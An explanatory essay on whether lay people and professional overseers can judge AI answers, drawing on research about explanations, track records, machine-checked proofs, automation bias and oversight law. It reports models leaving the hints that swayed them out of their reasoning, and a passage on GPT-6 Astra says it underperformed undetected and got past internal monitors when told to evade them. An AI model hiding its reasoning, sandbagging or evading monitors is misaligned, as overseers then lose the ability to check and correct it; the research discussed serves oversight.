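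Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning trace, the text it produces before its final answer, mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

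Young ran the same kind of test on 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer, so low rates are not universal. But a keyword search found such mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and only about 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer would usually miss the hint, even when it appears in the trace. The exact rates are uncertain, because Young has also found that different ways of classifying the same cases shift the overall figure by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that the type of hint matters too, with models often using a bare answer without mentioning it but being more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation.

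Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving something out is not the same as misreporting. Any short account of a model's computation has to omit most of it. They took reasoning that failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the model's answer more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had some effect on the answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also let models try repeatedly, and with 16 attempts one model mentioned the professor's opinion at least once on nearly 90% of questions. Models rarely mentioned hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, however often they tried, which is harder to explain by brevity.

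The objection is a good reason not to call all such reasoning fake. But it is less useful to the patient, who reads one explanation and needs to know whether the suggestion decided the answer.

Developers also rely on reasoning traces to spot misbehaviour by their own models, and how well a trace allows this is called its monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the drop a "substantial decrease".

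OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Some outside experts are more worried that Astra's design, a looped transformer, will become normal and lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

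This evidence weakens one reason for trusting an explanation, the idea that it shows what the model was really doing, but it doesn't measure whether a tenant can check advice about a lease. Ordinary users also have less access to the model's reasoning than OpenAI's monitors do. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of the reasoning trace, and even an accurate summary would omit anything missing from the trace.

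### What explanations can still do

A lay judge can sometimes catch an explanation contradicting itself, such as when the drug dose in the second paragraph is double the dose in the fifth. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can expose a gross error, as when an AI diagnosing lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. They think this is rare, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer, so someone who rejects the explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch to know whether the answer is right, which a lay judge cannot do.

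Pointing to a source is more dependable. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, design guidance built on Fok and Weld's work, recommends this kind of evidence but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. Sources help less when the reader lacks the skill to judge the answer. The tenant can confirm that a statute contains the quoted words and still not know whether a court would apply them to this lease.

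Explanations may also teach people where a system tends to fail. Fok and Weld suggest that faithful explanations could help users learn an AI's abilities over time and help developers find faults. But users can only learn this way if they eventually find out which answers were wrong. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues complain in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations rarely influence real work.

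The strongest objection to the sceptical view concerns people who want to contest a decision. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* includes people's agency in decisions about them among the purposes of explanation. Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan and cites an income of £12,000 as the reason, when the applicant earns £21,000. She can spot that error even if she knows nothing about credit scoring. Faithfulness matters a great deal here, because correcting her income will not get her the loan if the real reason was her postcode.

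### Measuring how well models justify their answers

If explanations are useful only when they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers can measure that help directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability. A rater judges each answer without its justification, and then a rater judges it with the justification. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the judgment made without the justification was correct. The score is the accuracy of the judgments made with the justification, averaged equally across the four groups, so approving every answer scores only 0.5. On answers weighted this way, a score of *v* corresponds to a discrimination of 2*v* − 1.

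Three small models scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on two sets of maths problems, a discrimination of roughly 0.5. On two sets of factual questions they scored between 0.62 and 0.69, or roughly 0.25 to 0.37. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues think this is because models become more persuasive as they become more capable. The comparison cannot distinguish this from the possibility that better models get only the harder questions wrong, and that errors on those are harder to spot anyway.

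The raters were AI models, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether they could stand in for people by asking 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justifications and 80.9% with them. They had passed a maths test to take part and could largely check the answers themselves, so their results reveal little about lay judges. The AI raters improved from 55% to 85% on the same problems when they saw the justifications. This is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately chosen problems on which AI raters did badly without the justifications, so some improvement was likely anyway.

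Rewriting the justifications in simpler language did not reliably help, and on the easier maths problems it lowered the scores of all three small models. Two methods that added information did better. For maths, the researchers compared each answer with other attempts at the same question and flagged disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since the added information gave raters grounds for judging the answers that simpler wording did not. However, a lay reader who rejects an answer because the stronger model flagged it still hasn't checked the claim and is relying on that model to check facts well.

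## The case for trusting a tested source instead of judging each answer

Relying on a source without checking its answers can be reasonable. Few people who take a prescribed drug have read the trials behind it, and most could not assess them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that beliefs like theirs can still be rational. A patient needs only good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons. The patient can rely on facts about the doctor, such as their training, without understanding the medical reasons.

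Hardwig thinks lay people who insist on thinking for themselves often end up with worse beliefs. A patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the doctor's knowledge can judge whether it is a good one. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

He also sets limits. A chain of people who trust each other must end with someone who has the evidence, and a lay person may refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of lying or of having an interest in the outcome. These suspicions matter more to a lay person than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the expert's arguments directly.

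Hardwig's account fits chatbots awkwardly because it is unclear whether they have reasons in his sense, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced their answers. Supporters of testing avoid this problem by measuring how often a chatbot's answers are right.

### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, which the table applies to a tenant whose two chatbots disagree about a lease clause.

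| Evidence | What the tenant could look at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Which chatbot answers the other's objections | Fluency can pass for knowledge |
| Agreement from other experts | What other chatbots or lawyers say | They may all have copied one source |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | A test of both chatbots by housing lawyers | The tenant has to trust the lawyers |
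| Interests and biases | Who paid for the test | A whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | How earlier answers fared in court | The record is often unavailable |

The tenant can use the first kind of evidence without following the arguments. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the novice has some reason to believe the first knows more. He is warier of speed and polish, which chatbots nearly always have, because a well-coached witness can show both without any expertise.

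Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias conclusions. Among studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People have the same reason to suspect a developer's test of its own chatbot.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. But a novice who cannot answer questions in a field seems unable to judge an expert's past answers either. Goldman's solution is that some claims become checkable later. When he wrote, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone outside in Santa Fe will know. Similarly, a driver who has no idea what is wrong with a car can tell that it starts after the mechanic's repair. If the mechanic keeps choosing the right repair from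 hundreds of possibilities, luck is an unlikely explanation.

The tenant is in a worse position than the driver because many lease disputes never reach a court. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally get the records they need. Even so, judging each answer looks worse. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes Goldman's approach but agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves.

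### Extending the argument to AI

According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018), Goldman later argued that algorithms such as Google's search engine count as experts.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that a medical AI's accuracy in careful tests can matter more than an explanation, since medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to do so because they had evidence that it worked. London wants hospitals to use an AI system only for the tasks on which it has been tested.

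Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, made a similar argument about computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation reliably produces correct results. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against its specification and the world, checks that its results survive changes in the assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts who built it. Most users cannot inspect this evidence, so they depend on the experts who did, as in Hardwig's chain.

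*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a system's reasoning matches the user's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from observing how the system behaves, for example on a test set or in use, or from relying on an expert who has observed it. The tenant has little idea what good legal reasoning looks like, so only extrinsic trust is available to them.

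The rule for beating deference supports trusting a tested source when its record is very good. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a judge who catches every wrong answer but also rejects 2% of the right ones makes more mistakes than someone who accepts everything. But a record cannot show which answers are wrong.

### What a spot check can establish

Suppose a housing lawyer picks 300 of a chatbot's answers at random, checks them all correctly and finds no errors. If the chatbot's true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is

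(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate *e* is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers is about 4.9%. An error rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample, dividing three by the number of answers checked gives approximately this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers. If the lawyer finds one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

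The result holds however many answers the chatbot gives, so one lawyer's work can serve a million tenants. At 20 minutes an answer, it would take 100 hours. But it rests on several assumptions:

- The lawyer draws the answers at random from the kind of questions tenants actually ask. Questions from a law exam might be easier.
- The lawyer recognises every error. If half of the errors slip past, a clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 2%.
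- The lawyer fixes the sample size in advance and reports the result whatever it is. Of 1,000 chatbots with a 1% error rate, about 49 would pass, so a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the clean results proves very little.
- The chatbot stays the same. An update could change its error rate, so the new version needs its own test.

Even when all this holds, the limit applies to the average question. Suppose one question in 200 comes from someone living on a houseboat, and the chatbot gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.25%, and it would pass the lawyer's test about 47% of the time. A pass would be a good guide for most tenants but dangerously misleading for people on houseboats, who need a test on questions about houseboats.

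### Where a record stops being evidence

A genuine record of accuracy can still mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that learned from hospital data that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to give those patients intensive care at once. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that made its predictions true. The researchers found the problem by reading the model's rules, which counts against relying on accuracy alone. London's defenders can reply that nobody had tested the model for deciding whom to send home.

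Some answers are also too hard to check for anyone to build up a track record. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on ten research-level mathematics problems is "hard to establish without expert review". For the ten-year battery programme, even experts would have to wait for the outcome, and one team would need 3,000 years to run 300 such programmes one after another.

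A developer could instead test the AI on shorter projects and hope that its record carries over. Goldman's eclipse example supports this inference only when the same method produces the old predictions and the new one. An AI that plans six-month experiments well may still be poor at anticipating what happens in year eight. A capable system might also do careful work where people can check it and careless or dishonest work where they cannot. If testers draw their sample from real use after the AI has answered, it cannot spot a formal test, but it may still be able to tell which questions people can check.

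Defenders of testing can point out that people face the same difficulty with human experts. No surgeon has a record on a new kind of operation, yet patients still do better relying on an experienced surgeon than on their own opinion. That is a good reason to prefer a tested AI to a lay judge's guess, although it doesn't provide a number like the lawyer's 1%.

### Agreement between similar systems

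A tenant who cannot find a test of one chatbot might ask a second, but another source's agreement is evidence only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with him, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. An answer they agree on is more likely to be correct the less often they are wrong about the same questions.

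| Share of the first chatbot's errors that the second also makes | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 850 | 50 | 94.4% |
| 100% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

In the last row, the tenant learns nothing from the second chatbot. Measurements suggest that real systems share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also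 found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The systems in both studies are now old, so the rates may have changed.

Disagreement is more useful than agreement. In the first two rows of the table, the chance that the first chatbot is right falls from 90% to 50% when the second contradicts it. A developer can also measure how often two systems make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, and use that to decide how much weight to give their agreement. But the systems may share different errors on questions nobody can check.

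### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, people can check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run the kernel, so nobody has to take the AI company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is much simpler than a language model, and mathematicians have tested it on a large body of known results.

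A valid Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it uses, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because those do not go below zero. Lean will therefore accept a proof that (3 − 5) + 5 = 5, though most readers would expect the answer to be 3. An error like this is easy to spot in one line but much harder to spot in the definition of a smooth fluid flow. Someone also has to confirm that the proof adds no axiom that assumes what it is meant to prove. A passage in the Lean community's chat archive makes the general point that an expert must still judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended question.

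The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

Still, the expert has much less to do, because they can read the statement and the definitions behind it instead of following the whole proof. Until recently, few people could work this way, because translating a proof into Lean took so much work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, roughly estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate one 166-page paper by OpenAI, which OpenAI's system translated in 17 hours.

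### What checking has found in OpenAI's proofs

That paper, published in September 2026, claims to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, and a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean version often sets stronger conditions than the paper on how fast certain quantities can change, for example in an estimate in the paper's Lemma 8.6. Passing the kernel's check therefore does not show that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean version contains a solution different from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

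On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

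The 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the release, are those in which somebody had found a problem by the second day, and some of the revisions only clarified conditions, so 2.4% is not an estimate of the release's error rate. A spot check would need experts to draw manuscripts at random and work through each one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

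The release is also a poor record of how reliable the model is. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model handles badly, or how much to trust its next proof.

Some manuscripts are hard even for specialists to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A Lean version would show that the formal theorem holds but would not help a mathematician understand why.

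OpenAI handled two later results in different ways. In late October it claimed that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It published the proof with a Lean version, and three specialists agreed to coordinate the checking. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia.

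OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. For now, mathematicians outside the committee, like Hardwig's patient, can judge the claim only by what they know about the people and the system behind it.

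## How well human overseers catch errors in automated advice

Organisations that adopt a tested AI system often also ask an employee to review its output. A caseworker may review benefit claims that a system has flagged as fraudulent, and a judge may see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. These overseers usually know more about the subject than a layperson does, and checking is part of their job. They can still miss an error, either because the information they have does not reveal it or because they do not check.

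Suppose the system flags a claimant for hiding earnings from a second job. If the claimant declared the job on page four of the form, a caseworker who reads the whole form will find the mistake. But if the earnings belong to someone else with the same name, a caseworker without access to the tax records cannot find that out, however long they spend on the file.

### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an error of omission). Carefully reviewing the cases a machine flags does not prevent errors of omission. If a system flags 200 of 10,000 claims for possible fraud and the caseworker reads only those, nobody checks the other 9,800.

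A heavy workload makes errors harder to catch. A caseworker with 60 flags to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If 2% of the flags are wrong, that is about one error a day, so nearly all the checks find nothing and it is hard to stay attentive. Skipping a check also often seems right afterwards, because the caseworker may never hear about the wrong flag that got through.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who repeatedly chose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer unchecked, and checking it. Users learned how good an answer was if they checked it, but got a weaker and more flattering impression of the AI if they didn't. Biswas measured overreliance by counting one point for each wrong answer accepted unchecked and half a point for each partly right one. The average score per task rose from about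 0.3 to about 0.51 when users were influenced by seeing others skip checks. Letting users see colleagues who did check reversed the effect. Biswas assumed that people copy their colleagues, so the simulation shows how a workplace could stop checking but not how often that happens.

### What happens when people have a reason to look

To find out how many errors people miss because they don't look, researchers can give them a reason to look and count how many more they catch. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, using seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Anyone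 who can add can check the answer, so a person who accepts "10 cents" from a chatbot has probably not checked it.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their discrimination (the difference between the two rates) was only 0.13.

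The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without it. People working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong. Those with access to the chatbot got 68.5% wrong when its answer was wrong, so the bad advice raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

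In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.06 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.05 |
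| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.08 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.35 |

Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, so people in the unpaid group could probably have caught many of the errors they missed. Under the rule for beating deference, this improvement makes checking worthwhile when the AI's accuracy is below about 84%, rather than about 62%. People were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones under the time limit, but that difference could be due to chance.

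Even with payment and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong advice. Some probably could not have solved the problems themselves, since people who worked without the chatbot under the same conditions got 36% wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so it is unclear which helped more. A caseworker reviewing fraud flags is unlikely to get feedback within seconds of each decision, and might not respond like a student or an online volunteer solving puzzles. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

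Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But their participants accepted the chatbot's advice almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right, and it was wrong about half the time.

### People and AI together in 106 experiments

A judge's mistakes matter less if the person and the AI together still do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and separately with people alone.

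The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. A value of −0.23 means the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
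| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than alone. But when the AI was better at the task than the person, as it is when the judge is weak, the AI alone would have done better than the two together.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

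The bird classifiers were better than the hotel group at choosing between their own answers and the AI's. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, a person who always chose the right answer when either had it would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews. The bird classifiers came within five points of their figure, while the hotel group fell 19 points short.

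The results behind these averages vary widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute nearly 98% of the variation in the main comparison to real differences between the experiments. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On creative tasks, such as writing, they did better (*g* = +0.19), though that difference could be due to chance. Most of the experiments predate widespread use of today's chatbots, and the tasks may not resemble workplaces where the person and the AI each handle a different part of the job.

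### Warnings and medical practice

A common response to automation bias is to warn people that an AI makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on warnings and other ways to prompt checking, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" while using it to help with diagnoses were no less likely to take its advice than students who saw no warning.

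Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising than giving a general warning. Across three kinds of task, descriptions of an AI's weak points helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately. A doctor who knows that a system often misreads scans from one type of machine, for example, can spend more time on those scans. However, Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure whether people rely on the AI in the end, and few measure whether they became suspicious or tried to check. So when a warning has no effect, it is often unclear whether people ignored it or checked the answer and missed the error.

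Relying on AI may also weaken overseers' skills over time. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on endoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to examine the inside of the body. It found that repeatedly deferring to an AI's recommendations can erode doctors' ability to make diagnoses without it. Doctors who could once recognise the AI's mistakes may then lose that ability, and telling them to look harder would no longer be enough.

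### Court judges and risk scores

Researchers can study how experienced professionals use automated advice in courts, where decisions have real consequences. Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores. Most of the tools that produce them are much simpler than a language model. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, adds up points for nine factors.

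Researchers have run one randomised field trial of such a score, the Public Safety Assessment, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they deferred to it, because in many cases they might have made the same decision without it. Seeing the score made no significant difference to how often judges released people who went on to reoffend, or how often they were too strict with people who would not have.

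Judges also had good reason to disagree with the score. In an analysis of the trial, its recommendations led to more mistakes about reoffending than the judges' own decisions and were needlessly strict more often. Because the judges did better than the score by that measure, the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues would suggest that judges using the score should have done better than judges alone, but in this court they did not.

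Another study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though this was a poor predictor of misconduct. Overseers can improve on a system's decisions when they have relevant information that it lacks, but they also need to know which information matters.

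Judges have difficulty learning from experience whether they were right to override a risk score. If a judge ignores a low score and jails the defendant, nobody will find out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers can partly get around this problem by comparing judges who are randomly assigned similar cases but differ in how readily they release people, but an individual judge has no such comparison to learn from.

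Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of automation bias in these studies. Court judges often override the scores, and a study of sentencing in Virginia found that the recommendations had less influence over time. This is good evidence that not every professional gradually stops checking. But a bare risk score is easier to ignore than a chatbot's fluent argument, and judges are used to making their own decisions. Frequent overrides also do not show that judges catch the scores' errors. In Virginia, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from the recommendations, which may reflect the judges' own bias.

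### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee automated decisions. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. Automation bias can persist after training, and people who override an algorithm often make the decision worse.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can itself cause harm. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a fraud detector that wrongly accuses many claimants. The agency might struggle to defend letting the system stop payments automatically. Requiring a caseworker to approve every decision makes the purchase look safer, even if the caseworker has eight minutes per file and no access to the tax records. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved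 the decision. Green concludes that oversight rules create a false sense of security and help the responsible organisations avoid accountability.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if the public approved.

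The evidence from the courts supports part of Green's argument. Judges often overrode the Public Safety Assessment, but the trial found no improvement in outcomes. But some judges in the 62-judge study beat the algorithm, and the Wharton participants caught far more errors with payment and feedback, so oversight can work for some people under some conditions. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could show that its own caseworkers catch errors, for example by planting known mistakes in their files.

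### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interfaces. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

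The law requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the law calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain uses in policing and border control.

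None of these duties applies yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The date for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. A table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties for stand-alone systems.

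The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, because general warnings have weak effects. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on the companies that provide the systems and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can explain automation bias in the manual, but the benefits agency decides how many files a caseworker has to review in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish whether someone is aware of their own bias.

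Effective oversight is also hard to define. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes the lack of clear standards for deciding when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A regulator could check that a system has a stop button far more easily than whether the overseer would know when to press it. If inspectors look mainly for buttons, manuals and training certificates, an agency could satisfy them without catching many errors, as Green fears.

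### The case for keeping a person in charge

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that removing the rules would not make overseers better at their jobs. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making*, written during an earlier British debate about data protection law, argues that the law should require genuine review and forbid using an official merely to rubber-stamp a computer's score. Under such a rule, claimants have grounds to challenge a decision if they can show that nobody really read the file.

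Clear responsibility can also give organisations a reason to check. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible. Courts have also penalised lawyers for submitting AI-written documents that cited nonexistent cases. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from these cases that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify what the AI produces, so a general warning about errors gives them limited protection. A rule that held the agency responsible as well as the caseworker would address much of Green's concern about blame.

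Sometimes an AI cannot be left to decide alone. A country may require a human judge to decide on bail, for example, however accurate the AI's score is. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in such cases it makes sense to compare a human and AI working together with a human working alone. On average, the human and AI together did better.

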